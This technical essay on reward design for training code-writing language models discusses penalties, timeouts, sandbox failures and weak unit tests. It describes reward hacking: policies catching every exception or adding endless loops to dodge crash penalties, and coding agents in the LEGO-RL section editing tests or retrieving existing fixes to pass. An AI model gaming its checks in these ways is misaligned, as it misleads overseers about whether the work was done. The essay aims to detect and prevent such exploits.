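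That rule of thumb is too lenient for broken code. Even at the highest typical reward, 0.8, it allows a penalty of only 0.4. A broken output that would have earned 0.8 would then keep 0.4, more than many valid outputs get. In the example with scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5, a penalty of half the mean (1.75) lowers the broken program's score from 5 to 3.25, which still gives it an advantage of +0.26. The rule also depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. That point is arbitrary for learned scores, so the rule could allow almost any penalty.

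The final maximum penalty of 0.85 doesn't follow the rule, since it is larger than any typical reward, but it fits the ranking condition much better. Typical rewards run from 0.1 to 0.8, a range of 0.7. The original maximum penalty was four times that range, and the reduced one is about 1.2 times.

This fit is only limited evidence. Krishnan and Evans also give 0.85 as the total penalty that originally overwhelmed the rewards, and their pseudocode replaces the reward with a penalty instead of subtracting the penalty from it. They also changed the prompts and added new penalties over the same period, without running a controlled comparison.

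The two rules also serve different purposes. A repetitive post may still be decent, so a penalty for repetition should only affect the choice between similar candidates. A program that doesn't parse is useless as it stands, so its penalty has to outweigh any reward the model gives it for other qualities. The timid model better illustrates the danger of checks that fail good work. For example, if the sandbox lacks NumPy, a heavy penalty teaches the policy to avoid the library much faster than a light one does.

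### Evidence from training runs

No published code-training run appears to subtract a batch-scaled penalty from a learned score. Support for the rule therefore comes from its derivation and from experiments with related methods.

The most direct comparison of penalty sizes comes from business process models, which are flow charts of how an organisation does its work. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, trained two language models to turn descriptions into such charts, written in a structured text format. Automatic metrics scored each valid chart between 0 and 1 for following the notation's rules, being easy to read and matching a reference chart, and the reward was the average of the three scores. A chart that didn't parse or convert properly, or was trivially small, got −1 in one version and 0 in the other.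 This fixed score replaced the average instead of being subtracted from it, but like a subtracted penalty, it affected how far failed charts scored below valid ones. The training algorithm was related to GRPO and computed advantages in the same way, with groups of four.

The penalty made no clear difference for Llama 3.1 8B. After fine-tuning on examples and then reinforcement learning, the model produced 102 valid charts out of 105 with the penalty and 99 without it, and none of the quality scores differed significantly.

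Qwen 2.5 14B also produced about as many valid charts with the penalty (101) as without it (104). But without the penalty, the model used nearly the same simple template for every description. Its score for following the rules fell from 0.888 to 0.750, with a standard deviation of just 0.002 across charts, and its match with the reference charts fell from 0.567 to 0.547. Readability rose from 0.923 to 0.964 because the template was simple.

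Rombach and colleagues report that, before reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned Llama produced only 36 valid charts out of 105, while Qwen produced 78. This contradicts their suggestion that the penalty didn't matter for Llama because fine-tuning had already taught it to write valid charts.

The arithmetic of the advantages offers a simpler explanation. Suppose three valid charts score 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85, and the fourth is invalid. The invalid chart gets an advantage of −1.72 if its reward is 0, and −1.73 if its reward is −1. A reward of 0 is already so far below the others that lowering it further barely changes the invalid chart's advantage. However, lowering it to −1 shrinks the gap in advantage between the best and worst valid charts from 0.29 to 0.13.

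This explains the Llama result but doesn't obviously explain Qwen's template. Rombach and colleagues think the penalty kept Qwen's charts varied because different descriptions need different valid structures. But the template was valid for nearly all the descriptions, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. Perhaps the weaker signal among valid charts slowed Qwen's convergence on the template, though they didn't test this.

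Chance may also explain the difference. If invalid charts count as 0, the model trained without the penalty averages a reward of about 0.747 on the test descriptions, and the one trained with it about 0.763. The first model therefore did slightly worse on the reward it was trained to maximise, which looks more like a run that got stuck than a policy exploiting its reward. Results also varied a great deal between runs. Rombach and colleagues implemented the version with the penalty twice, in separate code that computes the same reward. When both implementations started from a Llama without the fine-tuning, one ended with 88 valid charts and the other with 39.

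There is some evidence that the effect in Qwen is real. When training started from the original Qwen model instead of the fine-tuned one, the run without the penalty again scored lower on the notation's rules, at 0.784 against 0.875 and 0.895 for the two runs with it. For Llama without fine-tuning, however, the run without the penalty scored highest, at 0.850 against 0.664 and 0.839. Repeating each run several times would be more informative than testing another penalty value.

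*CodeDance* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the scaled rule. Its model answers questions about images by writing and running short programs over several turns. Each turn gets −0.5 if its code fails and 0 otherwise, plus a discounted share of the penalties from later turns. The method subtracts the batch mean of these values, divides by their standard deviation, and adds the result to a separate advantage for the whole answer. This is similar to the separate normalisation in *The Overthinker's DIET*, but uses statistics from the batch.

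The choice of −0.5 therefore has no effect. With −5 instead, the mean and standard deviation would be ten times as large and the normalised values would be the same. The strength of the penalty depends on how rare failures are. Ignoring the discounted share, a failed turn gets −1 when half of all turns fail, −4.9 when 4% do and −9.9 when 1% do. A developer who copies this method should probably cap the normalised penalty, because late in training a rare failure, possibly caused by the sandbox, could dominate an update.

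Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a large run, mostly on coding tasks, with 16 attempts at each of 1,568 prompts per step. The run penalises malformed output and faulty tool calls by multiplying the advantages of the tokens that contain the error. If the attempt as a whole did well, those tokens get an advantage of 0. If it did badly, their negative advantage is multiplied by a constant greater than 1. The penalty therefore scales with the advantages.

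The method then rebalances the rest of the batch. Suppose the failed attempts contain 1,000 tokens, each with an advantage of −0.5, and 100 of them belong to errors. Doubling the penalty on those 100 adds 50 to the total negative advantage, so the method compensates by weakening the penalty on the other 900 from −0.5 to about −0.44. Xiaomi says it does this because too much negative pressure can make the policy's output increasingly random. This risk is separate from the shrinking gap between valid programs and is another reason to keep penalties moderate.

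Multiplication can't replace the subtraction, though, because it never changes the sign of an advantage. A broken program that the reward model overrates would get an advantage of 0 at worst, and only on the tokens identified as faulty. Xiaomi's coding rewards come mainly from tests, which already give a failed program a low score.

The penalty can also depend on how many failures remain. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) contrasts two ways to do this for harmful answers. An earlier method, Safe-RLHF, sets a limit on harm and adapts the penalty's weight throughout training. The newer method keeps the weight fixed but applies the penalty only when the average harm in a batch exceeds the limit.

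Applied to code, the adaptive version would raise λ while more than, say, 2% of programs are broken, and lower it when the share drops below that. In GRPO, λ would need an upper bound, because a larger penalty can't reduce failures in groups where every program is broken. If most of the remaining failures come from such groups, λ would keep rising, and the differences in advantage between valid programs in the other groups would shrink.

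## How to score programs that time out

So far we have set penalties on the assumption that a failed check means bad code, but a timeout is weaker evidence. Program C, the version of `total` with an endless loop, always times out. The correct version also times out if a test calls it with n = 10 billion, because adding that many numbers one by one takes Python a few minutes. A timeout alone doesn't show whether a program would never finish or just needs more time.

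### What a timeout can mean

Whether a slow algorithm is a fault depends on the input sizes stated in the problem. Suppose the task is to add the integers from 1 to n. If n can be as large as 10 billion, a program that adds them one at a time doesn't solve the problem, and the policy should learn to use the formula n(n + 1)/2 instead. If the problem only mentions small values of n, a test with a much larger n is unreasonable.

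Some programs, such as web servers and games, are meant to run until someone stops them. Checking that the program exits within the time limit gives the wrong result for these, since a server that exits after a second has probably failed. A better check for a server is to start it, send it a request, look for a reply and then shut it down. The harness should use the prompt to determine whether a program may run indefinitely. If it used the code, the policy could escape the time limit by making any program look like a server.

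Other programs time out because they wait for input that never comes. The harness can supply input, or it can close the input stream so that Python raises an error immediately and the program crashes instead of timing out.

Search programs can also keep running until they reach the time limit. In *Beyond Inference-Time Search*, Massoudi, Apaza and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to write programs that choose the best combination of items under constraints. The policy converged on simulated annealing, which keeps trying random changes and so needs a stopping rule. Its programs ran for an average of 0.19 seconds, far below the 5-second limit, but a version with a poor stopping rule could have found a good answer and timed out before returning it.

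Finally, the program may be fine and the machine too busy to run it at its normal speed.

### What each score teaches the policy

Suppose the reward model gives program C a 5 this time, which is plausible because adding the line `n -= 1` to its loop would make it correct. The correct version scores 6, and program D, which returns the wrong number, scores 4. Program B crashes, so it gets the floor score of 1. The table shows the GRPO advantages for four ways of scoring C.

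| Score for the timeout | Correct | D (wrong) | B (crashes) | C (times out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same floor as a crash, 1 | +1.41 | +0.47 | −0.94 | −0.94 |
| A higher floor, 2.5 | +1.42 | +0.34 | −1.28 | −0.47 |
| Its learned score, 5 | +1.07 | 0.00 | −1.60 | +0.53 |
| None, because it leaves the group | +1.14 | +0.16 | −1.30 | none |

If programs that time out keep their learned scores, training reinforces program C. Once the other checks catch code that crashes or doesn't parse, endless loops are the main way left for broken code to earn a high reward. The policy can even turn a crash into a timeout by putting an endless loop before the faulty line. It can't hide a syntax error this way, because Python parses the whole file before running it.

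Leaving timeouts out of the group removes this reward but also the penalty, so nothing discourages loops directly.

Scoring a timeout like a crash discourages infinite loops, but it also makes the reward depend on how busy the machine is. Suppose all eight programs in a group are correct and would each get 1 on a pass-or-fail test. If one times out on an overloaded machine and gets 0, its advantage is −2.65 and the others get +0.38. All eight advantages should have been zero, but the update now pushes the policy away from a correct program. These errors don't fully average out, because they affect programs close to the time limit most. The policy therefore learns to avoid slow code, including correct code that is slow for a good reason.

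Dividing by the standard deviation gives such accidents more weight. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) omits that division, partly to keep one timing fluctuation from carrying too much weight. Without it, the advantages in the example become −0.875 and +0.125. Their absolute values then add up to 44% of the total for a group with four passes and four failures, compared with 66% under ordinary GRPO.

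A smaller penalty for timeouts is a compromise, but it works better as a fixed low score than as a subtraction from the learned score. If the learned score is high, a program stuck in a loop can still outscore valid programs after a small subtraction.

One way to choose the floor is to rerun a sample of timed-out programs with a much longer limit. If 20% of them are correct and worth 6, and the rest are endless loops worth 1, a timeout is worth 2 on average. A score of 2 is fair to the slow programs as a group, but it scores endless loops higher than crashes, which creates a small incentive for the policy to produce loops rather than crashes.

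With raw learned scores, giving every timeout a reward of zero has the same weakness as a gate, because valid programs may score below zero and so receive less reward than programs that time out.

### Published choices

Four published schemes differ in whether they score a timeout above or below a wrong answer. All four base the main reward on running the code rather than on a learned score. In the table, p is the probability that a program that finishes running is correct.

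| Scheme | Timeout | Wrong answer | Malformed code or output | Success | Finishing pays more than timing out if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *From Reasoning to Code* | −0.1 | −1 | −0.5 | +1 | p is above 45% |
| *Let Execution Do the Teaching* | −0.5 | 0 to just under 0.6 | −0.5 or lower | +1 | always |
| Laguna | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | +1 | p is above 0 |
| *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* | 0 | 0 | 0 | the speedup | p is above 0 |

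The first row is from the study that trained a policy to write Prolog. *From Reasoning to Code* stops a program after 5 seconds and gives it −0.1, the mildest penalty for any failure. The stated reason for penalizing syntax errors more than timeouts is to get the policy to write code that runs early in training. (A summary of the rewards in the same paper lists only the other three values, so the −0.1 may not have applied to every run.)

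As before, a program that finishes earns 2p − 1 on average, which beats a syntax error if p is above 25% but beats a timeout only if p is above 45%. A program that finishes with a 40% chance of being right, for example, earns −0.2 on average, while a timeout gets −0.1, so based on these scores alone the policy would do better to time out. A program that returns no result also gets −0.1, so the policy could get the same score without writing a loop.

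This difference directly affects the advantages that GRPO computes. Suppose a group of eight programs has one that is correct, six that are wrong and one that times out. The mean reward is −0.64. The timeout's reward is well above that, so it gets an advantage of +0.78, while the wrong programs get −0.53.

The policies don't seem to have exploited this much. The 3-billion-parameter model initially solved 35% of the problems in at least one of four tries, so its average single-try success rate was at most 35%. That is below the 45% threshold, yet training raised the four-try figure to 78%. One likely explanation is that GRPO can only reinforce what the policy already writes. If timeouts are rare at first, few groups contain one, while correct programs get a larger advantage whenever they appear.

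*Let Execution Do the Teaching* ranks these outcomes in the opposite order. In its default scheme, a C++ program that times out gets −0.5, the same as one that doesn't compile. A program that finishes but doesn't pass every test gets 0.6 times the fraction of tests it passes, so one that fails them all gets 0, half a point more than a timeout. This encourages a policy that can't solve a problem to write a program that finishes anyway, but it also favors printing any answer over a serious attempt that might time out.

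Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) applies the limit to an entire coding session, in which the model reads files, edits them and runs commands. A session earns 0 if it runs out of time or steps, or if the finished patch fails the tests. A malformed tool call, or quitting before a minimum number of calls, earns −0.1. Without the penalty for quitting early, a model facing a hard problem could get the same 0 by giving up immediately as by working until the deadline. If timeouts scored lower than failed tests, the model would benefit from handing in an unfinished patch just before time ran out. A developer may want this, because a partial fix is sometimes useful and long sessions tie up machines.

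*SyncPlan* (You, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) scores plans for teams of game characters instead of ordinary programs. A plan that times out isn't penalized, but it doesn't get the bonuses for success (0.45) and speed (up to 0.15). It keeps its credit for completed actions (up to 0.15) and suitable length (up to 0.25). For example, a plan of suitable length that completes half its actions before time runs out gets 0.075 + 0.25 = 0.325, compared with at least 0.85 for a plan of that length that completes every action and succeeds.

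The same scheme penalizes one cause of endless waiting much more heavily. If one character waits for a second while the second waits for the first, neither can ever move. The software checks for these circular waits at every step of the game, and a plan that ends in one loses a full point. It seems sensible to penalize a plan heavily when the software has proved that it can't continue, and not at all when it merely took too long. A harness for ordinary code could also penalize the simplest infinite loops, such as `while True: pass`, which an analyser can recognise before the program runs.

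No published comparison appears to change only the timeout score, so the case for each ordering rests mostly on incentives. One can reasonably argue for punishing wrong answers most, since a user notices a program that hangs but may not notice one that returns the wrong number. But a developer who wants the policy to admit that it can't solve a problem would do much better to reward a short message saying so than a program that hangs. For training on learned scores, a program that still times out under a generous limit should probably get the same floor as a crash, or one only slightly higher.

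### Limits that don't depend on the machine

A harsh score for timeouts does less damage if programs rarely time out by accident. Most harnesses measure wall-clock (elapsed) time, which includes time spent waiting for a busy processor, so a program can time out because the machine is overloaded.

Chambon and colleagues timed unchanged programs again on the training machines, where the programs competed with the model for computing resources. They ranked each program's speed against a fixed set of human solutions, and its rank moved by 41.2 percentage points on average. After comparing 36,660 pairs of measurements, they couldn't find a formula that converted these times into reliable ones. They moved execution to a separate cluster that isolates each program. Speeds drifted there too, but a simple correction raised the rank correlation between stored and new timings from 0.54 to 0.96.

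A slow machine affects a time limit much less than a speed ranking, at least on short tests. On the original tests in that study, programs took 0.088 seconds on average, and 99% of runs took less than about half a second. A machine would have to slow down more than tenfold before most of these runs hit a 5-second limit. In one training run, raising the limit to 10 seconds hardly changed the share of correct programs (46.4%, compared with 46.7%). Slowdowns matter more for tests with large inputs. On the tests the team built to measure speed, the slowest 1% of runs took at least 3.7 seconds.

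A developer can reduce the noise by limiting processor time, which counts only the time the processor spends on the program. Counts of executed instructions vary even less, though Chambon and colleagues point out that these counts are further removed from actual running time.

Simulation removes timing noise completely. In *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained policies to rewrite slow C++ programs to run faster. They ran each program on gem5, a simulated processor that counts clock ticks. The same program always uses the same number of ticks, however busy the real machine is. The harness stops any rewrite that uses more than three times the original's ticks and gives it a score of 0. The drawback is that checking the programs took more computing than generating them, even though the team compiled identical rewrites only once per step.

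Even with exact timing, a reward can discourage attempts at faster programs. In this scheme, a copy of the original program always earns 1 and a failed rewrite earns 0. Before training, 74.4% of rewrites were incorrect and only 2.1% were both correct and faster, so attempting a faster program usually earned less than copying. The model trained with GRPO soon learned to copy its input. Over 98% of its programs were correct, but its average reward settled just below 1. The method that Ramasubramanian and colleagues propose gives more weight to rare high rewards and reached an average reward of 2.92.

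Limits on processor time or instruction count can't catch a program that is waiting for input, since it executes almost no instructions, so the harness also needs a long wall-clock limit. Having both kinds of limit helps identify the cause of a timeout. A program that hits the processor limit is either looping or slow, while one that hits only the wall-clock limit was waiting for something, possibly a free processor.

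### Limits based on reference solutions

A single time limit for every problem is too short for some and wastefully long for others. If a problem has a known solution, the harness can time it and allow new programs a multiple of that time, as Ramasubramanian and colleagues do.

The multiple has to be generous if the aim is only to catch endless loops. Chambon and colleagues used much tighter limits to teach models to write fast programs. In one version, each test's limit was a percentile of human solutions' times on that test. Different solutions are fast on different tests, so a correct program can easily be too slow on some of them. The three policies trained this way solved 31.0% to 35.5% of the problems after 5,000 steps, compared with 42.9% for a similar run without such limits. The team stopped these runs early because too many groups had identical scores.

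Another version ranked the human solutions by their speed across all tests, then set each test's limit to the slowest time among the fastest 80%. A policy trained with these limits solved 45.0% after 10,000 steps, close to the 46.9% of a policy trained on the same kinds of tests without them. Using only the fastest 20% lowered this to 39.2%. A fixed limit of half a second did at least as well as any of these, at 47.3%, so using reference solutions to set limits isn't worth much effort if all the tests are of similar size.

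Developers who rely on reward models often have no reference solutions from which to set a time limit. They could instead set it at, say, ten times the median time of the programs in the group that finish. The limit needs a minimum of a second or two, because wrong programs often finish almost instantly and lower the median.

### When the sandbox fails during scoring

When a run ends because a container crashed or a network connection dropped, the best score is one that has no effect on training, as with other sandbox faults.

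When the sandbox fails on a program, *Let Execution Do the Teaching* gives that program the average score of the valid ones in its group. Suppose three programs have valid scores of 1, 0.3 and −0.5, and the sandbox fails on the fourth. Counting the failure as an ordinary timeout would give the fourth program a score of −0.5 and an advantage of −0.92. Giving it the average of the other three, 0.27, makes its advantage 0. If no program in the group has a valid score, they all get 0 and the group has no effect on training.

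If the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, the filled-in score has a small side effect. Because it equals the group mean, it lowers the standard deviation and makes the other three advantages about 15% larger than they would be if the program were removed from the group.

In *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon*, Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026) train on one attempt per problem, so they have no group average to substitute. They leave an attempt unscored if an infrastructure failure interrupts its evaluation or if its set of tests is empty.

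Both approaches require the harness to detect its own failures. In one of the training setups in *Let Execution Do the Teaching*, the harness prints a completion marker containing a new random code for each run. If the harness reports a pass but the expected record of results is missing, the sample counts as an infrastructure error. A slow machine is harder to detect because the harness still works normally. Running a known correct solution also helps here. If it normally takes 0.1 seconds and suddenly takes 4, timeouts on that machine are weak evidence of a fault in the code.

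Leaving too many failures unscored creates another loophole. A program that uses up all the memory may crash its own container. If the harness misclassifies this as an infrastructure failure and leaves it unscored, the policy will never learn to avoid such programs. Running the program again in a fresh container, preferably on a different machine, usually identifies the cause. If the program fails again while a known solution passes, the failure should count against the program.

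Rerunning programs that time out is practical if timeouts are uncommon. If 5% of a batch of 1,024 programs time out, running each of those once for 5 seconds and again for 20 seconds takes about 21 minutes of processor time, or 20 seconds spread over 64 processors. If half the batch times out, this takes ten times as long, and it makes more sense to find out why before training continues.

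## Programs that run but are wrong, and how far unit tests help

Program D, which leaves n out of the sum, parses, runs without an error and finishes within the time limit, so none of the checks so far changes its score. Once crashes and endless loops reliably score low, a policy that can't solve a problem scores best by writing a wrong program that still runs.

### What still passes

The easiest way to write a program that runs but is wrong is to return a constant. A version of `total` that consists of `return 0` never crashes, and `return 10` even passes the unit test for n = 4. Another way is to leave the hard part unwritten, for example by handling n = 0 correctly and then using `return n`, with a comment that the other numbers will be added later.

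A policy can also keep a bug and suppress its symptom. This is program B again, with its misspelled `reslt`, inside a handler that catches every ordinary error:

```python
def total(n):
    try:
        result = 0
        for i in range(1, n + 1):
            result += i
        return reslt
    except Exception:
        return 0
```

The misspelling still raises an error on every call, but the handler catches it and returns 0.

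The hardest case looks like good work:

```python
def total(n):
    """Return the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n."""
    if not isinstance(n, int) or n < 0:
        raise ValueError("n must be a non-negative whole number")
    return n * (n - 1) // 2
```

The function returns 6 for n = 4 because its formula has a minus sign where it needs a plus. But it has a description, checks its input, and uses a faster method than the correct one-line version. A reward model that has learned to associate these features with good code may well score it higher than the correct version.

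Models write code that runs but is wrong even when nothing rewards them for it. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) describes a model's patch that hard-coded directory paths, whereas the human fix called a utility that picks the right directory for each operating system. Other patches changed the right lines but overlooked edge cases. In one session, the model ran an editing command that matched nothing in the file and so changed nothing. The command still returned exit code 0, which conventionally means success, so a check based only on exit codes would have passed it.

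A runtime check can catch some of these programs without any correct answers to compare against. If the harness calls `total` with 4 and with 10 and gets the same result, something is probably wrong. The harness can also test a property of the answer, such as whether `total(n)` minus `total(n - 1)` equals n. Program D, the constants, the hidden error and the wrong formula all fail that test for n = 4. But somebody has to think of the property for each problem, and a program that added 7 to every right answer would still pass.

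### Why a check for errors can reward hiding them

Program B and the version that catches its error contain the same mistake, and neither returns the right answer for any n above 0. Suppose the reward model gives both a 3, the correct version a 6 and program D a 4, but crashing lowers program B's score to the floor of 1. Among these four programs, program B then has an advantage of −1.39 and the version that catches the error has −0.28. If that version is the only program in a group of eight that runs, the gap is much larger, with +2.65 for that version and −0.38 for each of the seven that crash.

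Raising the penalty for crashes strengthens the incentive to catch every exception. If a fraction q of a policy's programs crash and each crash carries a penalty of λ, a handler that catches everything raises the average reward per program by qλ. With λ = 6 and q = 0.3, that is 1.8 points, which could easily exceed the difference in learned score between a mediocre program and a good one. The incentive is also strongest on the problems where the policy makes the most mistakes.

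Pass-or-fail unit tests mostly remove this incentive, because a wrong answer scores the same as a crash. Partial credit can bring it back. If there is one test for n = 4 and one for n = 0, program B fails both. The version with the handler returns 0, so it passes the second test and scores 0.5.

A web server should survive one malformed request, so banning exception handlers outright would be too crude. Pylint can warn about handlers that catch too much, and a developer can respond by running more tests. Some test harnesses enforce time limits by raising an error inside the program's own process, where a broad enough handler can catch it. Killing the process from outside avoids this problem.

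The same mistake can happen in the harness. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) examines a production system of language-model agents that automatically checks its own condition. A summary function counted only the checks that returned "fail" and ignored those that crashed, so the system reported that everything was fine. Later, another component looked for the code of 67 checks in the wrong field, found nothing, ran an empty program for each and recorded 67 passes. The operators noticed only months later, when they broke something on purpose to test a new check and the check didn't fail.

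Regularly running a few known-broken programs through the harness would show early on if it was passing code it should fail. A known correct solution wouldn't reveal this fault, because it should pass anyway.

### Training on syntax alone

Ouyang and colleagues used each kind of check alone as the reward. They trained two diffusion language models, DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder, which start from a row of blanks and fill in the program over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. They tested both on LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems, and counted a problem as solved only if all three sampled programs passed every test. The figures are percentages.

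| Only reward during training | DiffuCoder | Dream-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Code can be extracted | 14.0 | 8.1 |
| Code parses | 7.3 | 7.7 |
| Pylint score | 15.5 | 4.0 |
| Similarity to a reference solution | 13.8 | 7.5 |
| Unit tests | 14.9 | 3.6 |

DiffuCoder solved about half as many problems when it was rewarded for code that parses as when it was rewarded for code that passes tests. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that rewarding only well-formed code encourages programs that parse but are wrong. On the two sets of easier problems, results under the two rewards differed by only about two points.

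That explanation doesn't account for the first row. Extraction is an even weaker requirement than parsing, yet the policy trained on it solved 14.0%. Perhaps the extraction reward did little harm because almost every answer soon earned it, so it stopped affecting training. A syntax reward gives the policy more room to change, for instance towards simple code that parses easily.

Dream-Coder's results show the opposite pattern, with tests the worst reward and syntax among the better ones. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that test rewards can be unstable when the evaluation problems differ from the training problems. The table doesn't establish which reward is best, because it has only one score for each combination and the rankings differ so much. It does show that a policy trained on a perfectly accurate syntax check can still be poor at solving problems.

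Static checking may have helped DiffuCoder because Pylint flags some trivial programs. If a `total` function returns 0 without using n, Pylint reports the unused argument, but it does not flag the plus sign.

### Tests that accept wrong programs

Unit tests can reject every wrong version of `total` above, but only if they use suitable inputs. If the only tests are n = 0 and n = 1, a program that returns n × n passes both.

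Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how such gaps affect training. MBPP, the collection of short Python tasks, has about three tests per task, and a later project, MBPP+, generated about 105 more for each. Zhang used GRPO to train two sets of policies on the same 250 tasks, with the same random seeds and the same amount of compute. One set got its reward from the original tests and the other from the extra tests. The main model had 1.5 billion parameters, and each version ran five times for 400 steps. Zhang registered the main questions and the criteria for answering them before collecting the data, which prevents choosing the most flattering analysis afterwards.

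In the runs with the original tests, 8.82% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests. The paper's averages during training are higher, at around 15%. A correct program can fail an extra test because the generated tests contain mistakes. Some use inputs that the task doesn't allow, and others require a convention that isn't in the task. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 failing programs using written rules and confirmed that 47.57% were wrong. This share is very uncertain, with a range of roughly 36% to 60%, because many of the programs came from the same few tasks. It was initially 68.84% and fell as Zhang found more faults in the tests.

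About 4% to 7% of the rewarded programs were definitely wrong, depending on which of the two averages is used. For two other small models, 45% and 63% of the suspicious programs were confirmed to be wrong.

Training with the weaker tests had no measurable effect on the policies' ability to solve new tasks. On 292 tasks not used in their training, the policies trained with the stricter tests solved 0.20 percentage points more. The upper limit of the estimate was 0.75 points, half of the 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable loss. Both sets of policies improved on the original model. However, the training reward was 8.37 points higher with the weaker tests, so a developer watching only that number would have overestimated the policy.

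The result is surprising because a weak test makes the same mistake every time. A verifier's errors tend to average out if they are random and change from one attempt to the next. But a test that accepts n × n accepts it at every step, and GRPO then reinforces it as strongly as a correct program. In 11.9% of the groups where any program passed the original tests, the extra tests rejected every program that had passed, so GRPO reinforced only wrong programs.

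Zhang argues that training selected errors the model was already making and didn't teach it to look for new ones. The share of these programs was about the same at the end of training as at the start, and the untrained model produced the same wrong outputs on most of the tasks where the problem was worst. On the worst task, the 55 confirmed wrong programs were all different, so the policy hadn't settled on one trick. Running two of the models for 800 steps also gave no sign that the share was growing, although the experiment could have missed a moderate increase for one of them.

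These are small models working on short problems, and Zhang makes no claim beyond that scale. A stronger policy with more training might find and repeat an exploit. Weak tests also occur in larger tasks. Rajan's audit of two public collections of repository tasks, which Zhang cites, found that the tests for 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution.

Before training starts, a developer can find most of the tasks whose tests accept wrong programs. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and, among those that passed the original tests, measured the share that failed the extra ones. The ranking of tasks by this share closely matched the ranking during training (correlation 0.80). On the tasks that the audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the others. The audit needs a second, stricter set of tests,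 but only until the developer has decided which tasks to repair or drop.

### When passing the tests isn't doing the task

In Zhang's experiment, the policy could only write a function. A policy that works as an agent in a software repository can also read files, run commands and change the environment where the tests run, which gives it ways to pass them without solving the problem.

*LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists six ways in which the test reward failed to reflect whether the task had been done, all found while building a training system for coding agents. In three of them, the agent took a shortcut by finding the existing fix in the project's history, downloading the fix, or editing the tests. Before the team added defences, the incidence was 4.6% to 20.5% for finding the fix in the history, 1.9% for downloading it, and 2.4% to 19.4% for editing the tests.

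The other three were faults in the environment that made the reward depend on something other than the agent's work. Some graders applied the reference fix themselves before running the tests, some needed a network connection, and some repositories hadn't been built completely.

If the grader installs the right fix every time, all attempts pass, GRPO gives each one an advantage of zero, and the only loss is wasted computing. But if one agent in a group takes a shortcut while the others work honestly and fail, the shortcut gets all the positive advantage. The shortcut can also spread to other tasks more easily than a wrong formula for one function, because it works in many repositories.

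Most of the defences remove opportunities to cheat. Du and colleagues hide the project's history while the agent works, restrict its network access with a component that the agent can't modify, keep the tests out of reach until grading, and undo any changes to test files. They also drop tasks with faulty graders and report when a setup fails instead of scoring it as 0. With these defences in place, training raised the share of solved problems on a standard set of repository tasks from 64.0% to 70.4% in one of three agent setups, and by 5.8 and 9.4 percentage points in the other two. The team says that the defences cover the failures it observed but can't guarantee that a policy won't find others.

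### Should tests replace the learned score?

Masud and colleagues would use execution wherever a reliable check exists and count preference rewards only once the program works, as *ReCode*'s gate does. They argue that learned rewards can be exploited and can drift as models change, while a test result doesn't depend on a model's score. They concede that execution rewards are often sparse, and resource-intensive for long tasks.

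Paul and colleagues reply that tests cover only code that runs by itself, and check only whether it works. A program that builds a database query by pasting in whatever the user typed can pass every functional test and still let an attacker read the database. They add that tests normally use well-formed inputs, so a program that mishandles bad inputs can pass. They think a reward model should complement execution and extend training to code that is hard to run.

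The survey's advice applies where a test exists, and the objection is mostly about problems without one, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to. They still disagree about problems with decent tests, where the best evidence comes from Zhu and colleagues. They trained policies on CodeScaler's scores and on pass-or-fail tests, using three collections of problems. The figures are average percentages of attempts that solved the problem, over four test sets.

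| Training problems | Policy size | Tests | CodeScaler |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder, verified tests | 8 billion | 37.01 | 38.56 |
| DeepCoder, verified tests | 14 billion | 39.12 | 43.35 |
| KodCode, generated tests | 8 billion | 33.54 | 35.26 |
| KodCode, generated tests | 14 billion | 37.73 | 39.44 |
| rStarCoder, generated tests | 8 billion | 35.43 | 36.07 |
| rStarCoder, generated tests | 14 billion | 38.42 | 40.60 |

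Training with CodeScaler, a learned reward model, gave a higher average score than training with unit tests in every comparison, though not on every test set. Training with SkyworkRM or AceCodeRM, two other reward models, did worse than training with unit tests. CodeScaler's advantage also depended on its size. With the smaller policy on the DeepCoder problems, training with the 1.7-billion-parameter CodeScaler gave a score of 35.40%, below the score from unit tests. The 4-billion-parameter version gave 37.20%, about the same as unit tests, and only the 8-billion-parameter version did clearly better.

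However, CodeScaler learned from tests, so this result isn't a win over them. In the first two rows, the policy trained on the same problems as CodeScaler, so the reward model had already seen right and wrong answers to them. The other four rows are a fairer measure of how it handles new problems. Its lead there was 0.6 to 2.2 points, against tests of lower quality.

Another experiment in the same paper shows how much those labels matter. Zhu and colleagues built a second reward model from programs labelled by KodCode's generated tests, then used both models to train a policy on the rStarCoder problems. They report three of the test sets:

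| Reward on rStarCoder problems | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests | CodeForces |
|---|---|---|---|
| rStarCoder's own tests | 23.30 | 29.44 | 13.19 |
| Reward model with labels from generated tests | 23.79 | 28.19 | 11.58 |
| Reward model with labels from verified tests | 24.50 | 30.75 | 15.95 |

With the weaker labels, the reward model did worse than plain tests on two of the three sets. The programs also came from different problems, so the labels weren't the only difference. Still, it seems that a learned reward can extend the information in good tests to problems without any, but can't make up for poor tests. The policy's average also fell, from 38.56% to 37.94%, when the team loosened the labels to count a program as good if it passed 70% of its tests.

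Every score in these tables comes from running tests, so the comparison does not measure readability or security, Paul and colleagues' main reasons for wanting a learned reward. It also treats the two rewards as alternatives, although a developer with good tests could use both, rejecting programs that fail the tests and ranking the rest by their learned score.

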